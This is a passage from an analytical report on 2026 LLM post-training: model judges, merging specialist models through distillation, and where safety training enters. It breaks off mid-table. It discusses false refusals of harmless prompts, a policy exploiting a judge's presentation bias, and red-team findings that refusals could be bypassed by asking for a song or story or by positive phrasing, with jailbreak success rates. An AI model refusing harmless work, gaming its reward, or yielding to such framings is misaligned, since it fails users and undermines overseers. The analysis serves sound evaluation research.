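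For the same reason, a judge's growing more lenient during training doesn't affect the updates, although the average reward then stops being a useful measure of progress. A bias toward some of the policy's answers over others does affect them. *Reward Engine* (2026) notes that model judges are sensitive to the position and presentation of answers. Shuffling the answers addresses the position bias, but a policy can still learn to use whatever presentation its judge scores highly.

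Errors that the model and its judge share are a more serious problem. Suppose a model answers a question about a treaty 16 times, wrongly dating it to 1921 in 12 answers and giving the correct year in 4. If the same model judges these answers and marks 1921 as right, each of the 12 gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the 4 correct ones gets −1.73, so training makes the correct year less likely. A judge with a reference answer would instead give +1.73 to each correct answer and −0.58 to each wrong one.

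Liu and colleagues' voting results suggest that such errors are common. Their judge averaged 67.9 with one sampled critique, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. If a judge were right 68% of the time and its mistakes were independent, a majority of 32 votes would be right about 98% of the time. The small actual gain means that the judge mostly repeats the same mistakes, which more votes won't remove. Some of these mistakes may reflect debatable benchmark labels, but a policy can learn to exploit the rest.

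Using a separate judge doesn't necessarily solve this. NVIDIA's judge started from the same supervised checkpoint as the model it was built to help train, so the two probably make many of the same factual errors. Alibaba's references and Moonshot's checkable tasks bring in outside information, but only where someone already knows the answer. *Reward Engine* tests a reward against counterexamples before training, repairs the failures, checks that each repair still handles the earlier cases, and then freezes the reward while it is in use. V4's judge, by contrast, keeps changing as the policy trains, so it may pass a test at the start of training and fail the same test by the end.

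## Combining separately trained models into one

Rules, tests and model judges suit different tasks, and by 2026 several developers had begun training specialists instead of applying all three to a single model. Each specialist is a copy of a model that learns one domain, such as coding or chat. The developers then combine the specialists into the model they release.

In their podcast on Interconnects, Lambert and Timbers give two main reasons for training specialist models separately and then combining them. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and agent tasks in a single run eventually improves some skills at the expense of others. Specialists also suit a large organization, because one team can work on coding while another works on chat. The second reason would hold even if the combined model were no better, so the popularity of specialists is weak evidence that they produce better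 models.

Training on every environment at once worked well for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, but by Nemotron 3 Ultra each domain made up only a small share of a batch. A specialist model trains on full batches from its own domain. It can also get worse at everything else without harming the merged model, as long as the merging step passes on only its specialty.

### Averaging weights

The simplest way to combine models is to average their parameters, as Meta did with Llama 3 runs that differed in data or settings. Those runs all had the same goal, so averaging evened out their differences rather than combining separate skills. For Qwen2, Alibaba did the merging during preference training. At each step, it blended the new update with the changes from supervised fine-tuning to limit the loss of earlier skills.

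Google DeepMind used an improved version of a method called WARP for Gemma 3. WARP, short for weight averaged rewarded policies, dates from 2024 and works as follows:

1. Several copies of the policy go through reinforcement learning separately. The KL penalty for each copy uses a moving average of that copy's own parameters as the reference model.
2. The developer averages the copies' changes from their common starting point. Two equally large changes in unrelated directions have a plain average only 71% as large as either one, so WARP uses a spherical average that keeps the full size.
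3. The developer moves the result part of the way back toward the starting point, which recovers some of the general skills lost in training.
4. The cycle repeats from the new model.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* names WARP but doesn't describe the improvements.

Averaging works less well when the models have learned different things. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested averaging on six specialists that the video company Kuaishou had trained from one checkpoint. A plain average of the checkpoint and the six specialists keeps only one-seventh of each specialist's changes. It recovered 24% of the specialists' average gain over the checkpoint, and it was worse than the checkpoint at general reasoning and agent tasks. When the researchers moved the checkpoint's weights gradually toward a single specialist's, business knowledge improved early. Reasoning and agent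 skills improved little until the weights were close to the specialist's, closer than an average of many models ever gets.

### Learning from one larger teacher

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's outputs. The student can imitate answers the teacher generated, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, or it can match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Probabilities carry more information because they also show which other tokens were likely.

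Google DeepMind has used both methods. For Gemma 2, a larger teacher model wrote most of the answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the student also learned to match the teacher's probabilities on answers it had written itself. Gemma 3 learned from a teacher in both pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, Google DeepMind sampled 256 entries per token from the teacher's distribution over a vocabulary of about 262,000, and set the probabilities of the rest to zero. In post-training, Gemma 3 learned from a large instruction-tuned teacher, which Google DeepMind does not name, and then went through reinforcement learning. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 89.0 on the MATH benchmark, up from 55.6 for its Gemma 2 predecessor. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much of this gain came from the teacher.

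El Abd and colleagues say only that Gemma 4's post-training was similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before answering. If the main techniques were the same, Gemma 4 learned from one large teacher rather than a set of specialists. But the largest Gemma 4 model scored 89.2 on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, while Gemma 3 27B scored 20.8, so training the new mode probably involved a good deal of undisclosed work.

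Alibaba post-trained its smaller Qwen3 models in a similar way. It first trained them to imitate answers from larger Qwen3 models, then had them generate their own answers and trained them to match a larger model's probabilities on those answers. Alibaba reports that this gave better results than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the processor-hours. The saving is plausible because reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole answer, while the larger model gives a signal for every token. However, the comparison excludes the processor-hours used to train the larger model.

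### DeepSeek-V3.2's specialists

DeepSeek combined six specialist models into DeepSeek-V3.2 through supervised fine-tuning. It trained the specialists with reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned a new model on examples they generated. After that, the new model went through a mixed reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek reports that the new model was only slightly worse than the specialists before this stage, and that this stage closed most of the gap.

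A known weakness of this approach is that the student learns from answers a specialist wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. If the specialists rarely make a certain mistake, their answers contain few examples of how to recover from it. Training on the student's own answers avoids this problem.

### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation trains a student on its own answers, using a teacher's token probabilities as the target. Gemma 2 and the smaller Qwen3 models had already used it with larger teachers. The newer method uses many teachers, usually the same size as the student, and each one covers its own domain:

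1. The developer trains a specialist for each domain, typically with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.
2. The student receives a prompt from one domain and writes an answer.
3. The specialist for that domain reads the answer and computes how likely it would have been to write each token, given the tokens before it. It doesn't write anything itself.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the specialist rates it higher than the student did, and less likely if the specialist rates it lower.
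5. The updated student answers new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

The loss is a weighted sum of KL divergences between the student $\pi_\theta$ and its teachers $\pi_{T_i}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i} w_i\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_i,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{T_i}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the set of prompts for domain $i$, $w_i$ is the domain's weight, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. Researchers call this the reverse KL divergence because it averages over the student's answers. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers instead minimizes the forward KL divergence, which averages over those answers.

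Suppose the student is writing a program and gives its next token a probability of 0.6, while the coding specialist gives that token 0.2. The signal for the token is

$$\ln\frac{0.2}{0.6} = -1.10$$

so training makes the token less likely. If the specialist had given it 0.9, the signal would be $\ln(0.9/0.6) = +0.41$. If the two models agree, the signal is zero.

Lambert and Timbers trace the use of several teacher models to MiMo-V2-Flash, which the Chinese company Xiaomi described in a January 2026 report. Xiaomi began with supervised fine-tuning, trained about six specialists, and distilled them into one student model.

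### DeepSeek matches the whole vocabulary

For V4, DeepSeek kept most of V3.2's pipeline but replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist teachers. The teachers differ in subject and in reasoning effort. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate ones for three levels of effort, with different length penalties, so the merged model can answer quickly or think at length.

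DeepSeek also computes the loss differently from earlier work, which estimated it using only the token that the student generated, as in the example above. DeepSeek found that this estimate was noisy and often made training unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

A vocabulary of three tokens shows where the noise comes from:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Signal if the student writes it |
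|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.85 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The exact divergence is $0.6 \times 1.10 - 0.3 \times 0.85 = 0.41$. An estimate from a single token is 1.10, −0.85 or 0, depending on which token the student writes. These estimates are correct on average, but their standard deviation is 0.88, more than twice the divergence itself. The full comparison gives 0.41 every time. It also includes the teacher's higher probability for B, even when the student wrote A.

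The full comparison needs much more memory, because DeepSeek's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens and its framework has to handle teachers with trillions of parameters. DeepSeek therefore stores only each teacher's last internal state at each position and recomputes the probabilities when training the student. It says distillation largely avoids the performance losses common in weight averaging and mixed reinforcement learning, but gives no measurements with the claim.

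### Nemotron 3 Ultra's two iterations

NVIDIA distilled more than ten teachers into Nemotron 3 Ultra in two iterations. The student was the model from the combined reinforcement learning stage. After the first iteration, NVIDIA trained additional teachers from the improved student, then distilled them along with the earlier ones. In areas without a specialist, NVIDIA used a copy of the original student as the teacher to keep existing skills from drifting.

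At first, NVIDIA could not merge teachers whose training had differed too much from the student's. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* suggests that the student's answers were so unlike what these teachers would write that the teachers' judgments became unreliable. NVIDIA solved this with a warmup, a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on some of the teachers' training data.

| Benchmark | Student before | Distilled without warmup | Distilled with warmup | Teacher |
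|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional office tasks) | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

On the first two benchmarks, adding the warmup raised scores more than distillation alone did. NVIDIA doesn't report scores for a student given only the warmup, so part of the improvement may have come from imitating good examples directly.

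The final results also varied a lot between skills:

| Benchmark | Before | After first iteration | After second | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| TauBench Telecom (customer service) | 82.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
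| OmniScience (avoiding invented answers) | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The student did better than its teacher on Terminal Bench, especially on data science tasks, which NVIDIA thinks may reflect skills learned from the office-work teacher. The student improved least on tasks that depend on knowledge and long reasoning. The reasoning teacher had trained on a large set of DeepSeek-V4-Pro answers that were not used to train the student. A teacher can only rate what the student writes, so it cannot pass on a line of reasoning that the student almost never produces.

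DeepSeek and NVIDIA use the same name for their method but differ on its central formula. DeepSeek matches the teacher's full distribution. NVIDIA tried this too, but it brought no improvement and gave worse results on some agent benchmarks, so NVIDIA used only the tokens that the student wrote. It suspects that a teacher's full distribution becomes unreliable on text the teacher would not have written. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, lost 18.7 percentage points of recovery when they used only the written token. Their result is compatible with NVIDIA's explanation because they had first averaged the student with its teachers, which made the models more alike.

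### Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning

For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA started the student from the reinforcement learning checkpoint that the teachers had branched from, which should reduce the mismatch it had met with Ultra. A new problem was timing. Some benchmarks peaked after a few steps of distillation and then declined, while others improved slowly. NVIDIA therefore split the training into two stages and divided the prompts differently in each:

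| Teacher | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 35% | – |
| Reasoning | 25% | – |
| Alignment (chat and human preferences) | 20% | 30% |
| Vision tool use | 15% | 20% |
| Vision reasoning | – | 20% |
| Video reasoning and tracking | – | 20% |
| Frozen copy of the student | 5% | 10% |

In the second stage, NVIDIA sent prompts about reasoning and agent tasks to the frozen copy, which preserved those skills while chat and vision improved. The two stages lasted 30 and 40 steps and used about 56,000 prompts in total, with one answer per prompt in the first stage. The preceding 120 steps of reinforcement learning used at least 980,000 answers. Distillation was therefore a small part of the work, though NVIDIA also had to train the teachers.

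*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* also reports that NVIDIA weakened the signal in the second stage by changing the target from the teacher's probability to a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. In the earlier example, the target becomes $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.52$, and the signal shrinks from −1.10 to $\ln(0.52/0.6) = -0.14$. The mixture changes the signal most for tokens to which the teacher gives very low probabilities. If the teacher gave the token in the example a probability of one in a million, the original signal would be −13.3, but with the mixture no signal can fall below $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$.

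Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the smaller model in the same release, had no such stage. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, NVIDIA trained only the component that speeds up the model's output. Both models had learned from larger Nemotron models before post-training, over a trillion tokens each.

### Developers that took other routes

The outlines published with the podcast include three 2026 models that did not use multi-teacher on-policy distillation:

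- For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot used supervised fine-tuning on text and then joint reinforcement learning across coding, vision, reasoning and agent tasks.
- GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general requests. The outline also shows distillation between stages, so Z.ai used a related technique without a separate specialist for each domain.
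- For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft trained three specialists with reinforcement learning, used their reasoning traces for supervised fine-tuning, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Lambert and Timbers compare this to DeepSeek-R1, but the order is even closer to that of DeepSeek-V3.2.

The boundary is not sharp. In the conversation, Timbers names Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 among the models whose reports discuss specialists. Moonshot may have changed its approach since then, because Liang and colleagues list the report on its later model, Kimi K3, among those describing multi-teacher distillation.

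### Uneven skills after merging

Liang and colleagues found that the basic method can work poorly when specialists have moved far from the student. They compared ways of merging the six Kuaishou specialists:

| Method | Average score | Share of the specialists' gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Student before merging | 70.10 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
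| Weight averaging | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Basic multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| TIES, the best weight-merging method tested | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| IM-MOPD, the best earlier distillation method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Full proposed method | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Specialists, each in its own domain | 73.67 | 100% |

The whole range is only 3.57 points, so small changes in score look large as percentages of it. But the basic method also lowered the agent-task score from 72.90 to 69.26, which is harder to dismiss.

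One cause was answer length, because the basic method averages the loss over all tokens and so gives more weight to domains with long answers. The student's answers averaged 5,400 tokens on agent tasks and 1,100 on visual perception. With equal numbers of prompts, agent tasks would make up about 30% of the tokens and perception 6%. Performance on agent tasks got worse despite this extra weight.

Liang and colleagues made four main changes, and removing any one of them lowered recovery from the 91.3% that the method reached before a final correction:

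- Every teacher gets equal weight, regardless of answer length. A plain average over tokens lowered recovery by 30.6 percentage points.
- A frozen copy of the starting model acts as an extra teacher, much as in NVIDIA's pipeline. Without it, recovery fell by 30.5 points.
- The student starts from the average of its own weights and the specialists'. Starting from the student alone cost 19.9 points.
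- Training uses prompts that the specialist solves and the student does not. Random prompts cost 13.9 points.

General reasoning still lagged, so the developers averaged the reasoning specialist into the student again and ran ten more updates. This raised reasoning from 96.9% to 99.6% of the specialist's score, but business and domain knowledge each fell by about a point.

The full method's advantage over earlier methods was much smaller in a second test on public data, where it recovered 97.5% and IM-MOPD recovered 94.1%. Most of the Kuaishou benchmarks are internal, so outsiders can't repeat the first test.

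### Poor generalization beyond the training tasks

A student can also match its teachers on the tasks it trained on and still get worse at others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly with Qwen3-8B in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. Across their mathematics experiments, students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on benchmarks close to the training data. On harder competition problems, they scored 2% to 16% below the model they had started from.

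Part of this result follows from how the researchers sorted the benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as close to the training data only if all three specialist teachers kept at least 97% of the original model's score on it. The harder group therefore contained benchmarks on which at least one teacher fell below that threshold, and a student could have inherited the lower performance from that teacher.

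Two other experiments are more convincing. The first used Qwen3-32B as the teacher. It generally did better than the student's starting model on the hard problems, yet the student fell 3.7% below that starting model. The second used a very small model and arithmetic problems whose difficulty the researchers could control. A teacher trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations also improved on problems with 15 to 17. The student gained 93% to 96% as much as the teacher on the shorter problems, but only 76% to 86% as much on the longer ones.

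Student models also had trouble combining skills. After learning coding from one teacher and handling long documents from another, a student improved at each. But on coding questions about long documents, it scored 44, the same as before training, while its teachers scored 50 and 58.

These results don't show that developers should return to mixed reinforcement learning. In the mathematics experiments, it lowered scores on the hard problems by 15.7 points on average, compared with 11.2 for multi-teacher distillation. It did overtake distillation in another small arithmetic test, where a model had to combine two operations it had learned separately and distilled students stayed at around 80% to 90% accuracy. Reinforcement learning checks whether answers are correct, while a distilled student also learns its teacher's mistakes.

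Broader data helped most. When the researchers replaced 10% of a set of school mathematics problems with more varied ones and kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student beat its starting model on all five benchmarks. Mixing in coding prompts, with the starting model as their teacher, raised the AIME 2025 score by 6.7 points and lowered the school mathematics score by 0.2 points. NVIDIA's frozen copies of the student serve a similar purpose, and NVIDIA's prompts cover many more domains than these experiments, so the losses in its models may be smaller. However, in a limited test by Wang and colleagues on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, the problem was still not minor.

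## Where safety training enters the pipelines

The methods described so far can also teach a model to handle dangerous requests. A developer can write example answers, collect judgments about which of two answers is safer, or reward safe answers during reinforcement learning. It can also add a separate filter to the finished model. Meta worked on safety at every stage of Llama 2's post-training. The only safety training that DeepSeek describes for R1 comes near the end of the pipeline, and DeepSeek relies on a filter for much of the remaining protection.

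### Llama 2's definition of a safe answer

Meta asked its annotators to write adversarial prompts that varied in topic and technique. Touvron and colleagues list three groups of topics: crime, hateful or harmful behavior (including self-harm), and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine or law. The techniques included false premises, misspellings, metaphors and role play.

The guidelines also described a good answer as one that first addresses any immediate danger, then explains the risks, and then gives further information if possible. A bare refusal therefore fell short of the standard. Some of the examples were still strict. In one, an annotator's prompt asked for a brutal roast of the user with swearing, and the sample answer declined and suggested constructive feedback instead.

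Meta stopped collecting these safety demonstrations after a few thousand because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than an average annotator's. Meta then switched to safety comparisons, trained the safety reward model on them, and reused the adversarial prompts in rejection sampling and PPO. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early supervised version of the model wrote a plea from a supposed robbery victim, but the final version refused.

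Meta's third technique was context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it had received an instruction that is no longer there:

1. Meta put a safety instruction, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant," before an adversarial prompt.
2. The model answered, usually more safely than it would have without the instruction.
3. The safety reward model scored this answer and the model's original one.
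4. If the new answer scored higher, Meta removed the instruction and fine-tuned the model on the prompt and the new answer.

Annotators had labeled each prompt with a risk category, so Meta could also tailor its instructions to the category. For misinformation, it told the model to refute the claim, give evidence and point to further reading. These tailored instructions raised safety scores more than general ones did.

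The third step was necessary because, when an answer was already good, the safety instruction tended to make it worse by producing vague, generic warnings. The technique also led to more refusals on ordinary prompts, so Meta applied it only to adversarial ones.

### The safety-data experiment

To test whether safety training makes a model less helpful, Meta varied the amount of safety data. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples, so safety data made up at most about a tenth of the mix. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on each mix for two passes, then used its two reward models to score the six resulting models on separate safety and helpfulness prompts.

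The average safety score rose substantially as Meta added safety data, and the very low scores gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Touvron and colleagues suggest this was because the model already had enough helpfulness data.

"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" reports that models with more safety training answered some questions more cautiously. Meta's researchers therefore trained a classifier to detect refusals and measured false refusals, in which a model declines a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. They didn't count refusals of tasks the model can't do, such as joining a video call.

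False refusals increased with the amount of safety data. When trained on all of it, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of the helpfulness prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous but be harmless, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, which is a kind of candy. Words such as "bomb" could also trigger a false refusal.

The stable helpfulness score is weaker evidence than it appears. If one answer in 2,000 is a false refusal, and each false refusal lowers that answer's score from 1 to 0, the average falls by only 0.0005. The average could therefore stay flat while the model became much worse at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. Meta found the problem only because it measured refusals separately.

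The safety result also depends on a reward model trained using Meta's own annotators and guidelines. Meta describes the experiment as varying data from its human-feedback stage, but it trained the models with the supervised procedure, so the results provide little evidence about how PPO training against a safety reward changes a model.

### Red teaming and human ratings

Meta also had more than 350 people attack the model, a practice known as red teaming. They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. They found that early versions would call a request inappropriate and then fulfill it. They could often get around a refusal by asking for a song or story, or by phrasing the request in positive language. Meta used the red-teaming dialogues for further training.

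Meta tracked progress by counting the successful attacks each person wrote per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. On average, each new version also resisted 90% of the attacks that had succeeded in earlier exercises. The attackers targeted answers in English but also used prompts in other languages.

In the final evaluation, three raters scored each answer to about 2,000 adversarial prompts on a five-point scale. Meta counted an answer as a violation if at least two raters gave it a 1 or 2. Llama 2's chat models had violation rates similar to or lower than those of the other models tested, including ChatGPT. The Llama 2 models did worst on unqualified advice, partly because they sometimes left out a disclaimer. Touvron and colleagues warn that the content standards probably favored their own models.

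The ratings also show why a violation rate is incomplete on its own. Falcon, an open model from another developer, had a violation rate similar to that of Meta's 34-billion-parameter chat model. But its average rating was much lower because its answers, typically only a sentence or two long, contained little useful information. Such short answers also have little room for unsafe content.

### Llama 3 adds a separate filter

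Meta again built safety measures into post-training for Llama 3, and says the model balances helpfulness and harmlessness much better than Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* discusses these measures separately from the main account of post-training. Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a model that checks users' requests and the assistant's answers. Companies building on Llama 3 can use or omit this filter without retraining the main model.

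Meta also moved some of its safety work into pretraining between Llama 2 and Llama 3. For Llama 2, it avoided aggressive filtering of the pretraining data, partly so that the base model could still learn tasks such as detecting hate speech. It also found that models trained on less filtered data needed fewer safety examples later. For Llama 3, it removed known adult sites and websites ranked as harmful under its safety standards.

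Developers can also include safety in their general preference data, as Alibaba did by making harmlessness one of Qwen2.5's labeling criteria, but the effect of safety training is then harder to isolate.

### R1's safety training and its filter

R1's final reinforcement learning stage used 12,000 harmlessness questions, 66,000 general questions on helpfulness and about 80,000 reasoning problems. A safety reward model scored the answers to the harmlessness questions, but only during the last 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* does not list safety among the types of supervised training examples, which include writing, translation and factual questions. But DeepSeek reused part of V3's supervised set, which may have included safety examples.

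DeepSeek labeled the safety reward model's training data under "predefined safety guidelines" that it does not print. The policy it does print belongs to the filter on its own chat service, which works as follows:

1. After each exchange, a program compares the user's message with a list of keywords common in risky conversations.
2. If there is a match, the system sends the exchange to DeepSeek-V3 along with 11 written standards.
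3. V3 analyzes the answer and lists any standards that it violates.
4. The system uses this review to decide whether to withdraw the exchange.

Several standards cover the same topics as Meta's, such as crime, self-harm and unreliable medical advice. One addresses the fault that Meta's red team had found, stating that a disclaimer does not excuse unsafe content. Others cover topics Meta does not list. They require answers to follow local policies and laws, and they prohibit explaining how to get around network restrictions, glorifying "counter-mainstream culture", and predicting events that could cause public alarm, such as earthquakes or stock market crashes. Two developers can therefore both train for "harmlessness" but teach their models to refuse different things.

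### How R1 did with and without the filter

DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. GPT-4o sorted the answers to these questions into safe, unsafe and refused, and its labels matched people's on more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek preferred safe answers to refusals because a safe answer can explain the risk. It then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a set of 2,232. Jailbreaks are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training.

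| System | Unsafe | Refused | Unsafe with jailbreak | Refused with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
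| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

The filter cut R1's unsafe answers by two-thirds on direct questions and by 95% on jailbreaks. It must also have blocked some safe answers, because refusals on direct questions rose by 21.7 percentage points while unsafe answers fell by only 16.7. The share of direct questions that received a safe answer fell from 69.2% to 64.2%.

DeepSeek rates R1's safety without the filter as "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is roughly right for direct questions, where R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time and GPT-4o 22.0%, but wrong for jailbreaks, where R1 gave them nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1 because the results for other companies' models include any filters those companies use.

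But the missing filter can't explain most of the gap. DeepSeek says open models are more exposed to jailbreaks because people who run them locally have no risk-control system, but V3 without its filter gave unsafe answers to only 36.4% of the jailbreak prompts, and Qwen2.5, which DeepSeek also groups with the open models, did so for 29.7%. V3 and R1 share a base model, so the difference between them probably comes from post-training. The brief safety stage may be one cause. Another may be that R1 learned to work harder at whatever a prompt asks. DeepSeek warns that better reasoning can make a dangerous plan more practical.

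DeepSeek's summary of the results by topic is also misleading. The company says R1 does exceptionally well on questions about illegal behavior, but without the filter, 28.9% of R1's answers to those questions were unsafe, the highest rate of any system tested. With the filter, the rate was 6.6%, R1's lowest for any topic. The praise therefore applies to the service with its filter, not to the model that people can download.

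### Public benchmarks and other languages

HELM, an evaluation platform at Stanford University, tested R1 on four publicly available safety benchmarks. They cover clearly harmful requests, social bias, attacks collected by Anthropic, and a mix of dangerous questions and harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse. R1 averaged 96.4 out of 100, the lowest of the models DeepSeek compared but less than two points behind the best. The models differed much more when DeepSeek tested them with jailbreaks.

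DeepSeek ran two more benchmarks itself. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, R1 scored 35.0 without the filter and 89.3 with it. GPT-4o scored 72.7. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score to questions about copyright, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", but does not report a score with those questions removed.

Without the filter, R1's HarmBench score rose from 35.0 to 58.0 when its reasoning was hidden, so in many cases the unsafe material appeared only in the reasoning. DeepSeek's safety reward model had scored both the reasoning and the final answer, but the training evidently did not keep the reasoning safe.

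DeepSeek also translated its in-house questions into 50 languages. It gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer, then expressed the total as a percentage. R1 scored 74.2% without the filter and 85.9% with it, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o and 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A system that refused every question would score 80%, more than R1 without the filter. Frequent refusals can therefore produce a high score, and they account for part of the filter's gain.

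None of these tests isolates the effect of R1's safety training. DeepSeek compared successive versions of R1 on 21 measures of knowledge, reasoning, coding and chat, but none of safety. The comparison shows how the final stage changed R1's Codeforces rating, but not whether the 12,000 harmlessness questions made the model safer. Meta's experiment with different amounts of safety data had limits, but it did test the effect of training.

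### What DeepSeek reports for V4

*DeepSeek-V4* lists no safety section in its table of contents. In its account of post-training, it names specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, but describes no safety data, written policy or safety reward. DeepSeek merged more than ten teacher models into the final model, so an unnamed one may have covered safety. The rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify could also include safety criteria.

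The main evaluation compares V4 with other models on 22 measures of knowledge, reasoning, long documents and agent tasks, none of which is a safety benchmark. DeepSeek reports other results in detail, dividing a comparison on 3,170 Chinese writing tasks into categories as narrow as congratulatory messages and recruitment documents. The closing discussion of limitations covers the architecture's complexity and unexplained training instabilities, but not misuse.

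### Less safety work, or less of it in the reports

In these examples, the later reports devote less space to safety. Meta's Llama 2 report has a 12-page chapter on safety, as long as its chapter on fine-tuning, and another 14 pages on safety in an appendix. DeepSeek's R1 paper, which is mostly about reasoning, has two paragraphs on safety in the main text and about ten pages in a supplement. DeepSeek's V4 report has 16 pages on post-training and evaluation but no section on safety. These reports come from only two companies, however, so part of the difference may reflect the companies' priorities rather than a change over time.

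One explanation is that developers now do less safety training. R1 offers some support for this, since its post-training left it easier to jailbreak than V3. But R1 was a reasoning model with only a short final stage for general behavior, and DeepSeek may have done more safety training on R1's successors.

The other explanation is that the safety work moved elsewhere. Meta and DeepSeek had both put some of their safety measures outside the main model, Meta in Llama Guard 3 and DeepSeek in its filter. DeepSeek could also improve its filter without mentioning it in the report on V4, which the company presents as a preview focused on handling long documents efficiently. V4's contributor list includes more than 40 people under "Business & Compliance". Some of them may work on content rules, though compliance can mean many other things.

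R1's figures make the second explanation plausible for DeepSeek's own chat service, where the filter had a much larger measured effect than any published change to the model. For people who download an open-weight model, the two explanations can amount to the same thing, because they receive the parameters without the service around them. Meta released its filter model. DeepSeek published its review prompt and recommended that other developers build a similar system, but it described its keyword list only in general terms.

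Testing V4's released parameters on the questions and jailbreaks DeepSeek used for R1 would help decide between the explanations. An unsafe rate well below 85.9% on the jailbreaks would suggest that DeepSeek had improved the model's safety training without describing it, while a similar rate would suggest that the model's safety still depended mainly on the filter.

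## How closely the pipelines agree

Whether developers share a standard recipe depends on how many reports one compares and in how much detail. The comparison below covers eight components in fifteen reports, including two from developers not yet discussed. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (August 2026) describes a South Korean model with 314 billion parameters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the American company's first open-weight model, which has 501 billion parameters.

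### Eight components in fifteen reports

A component is "described" if the developer reports using it in post-training, and "said not to be used" only if the developer states this outright. "Not mentioned" means that this comparison found neither. Some columns need narrower definitions:

- Model-written data includes a teacher's token probabilities, from which Gemma 3 learned.
- A separate safety reward model is any model that only scores safety, including a language model prompted to judge it.
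- Rule-based rewards and model judges count only if they set rewards in reinforcement learning. Many developers also used them to filter examples.
- Specialist merging covers any way of passing specialists' skills to the released model, including fine-tuning on examples they wrote.

| Report | Model-written SFT data | Rejection sampling | Scalar reward model | Separate safety reward model | DPO | Rule-based reward | Model judge | Specialist merging |
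|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | described | described | described | described | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
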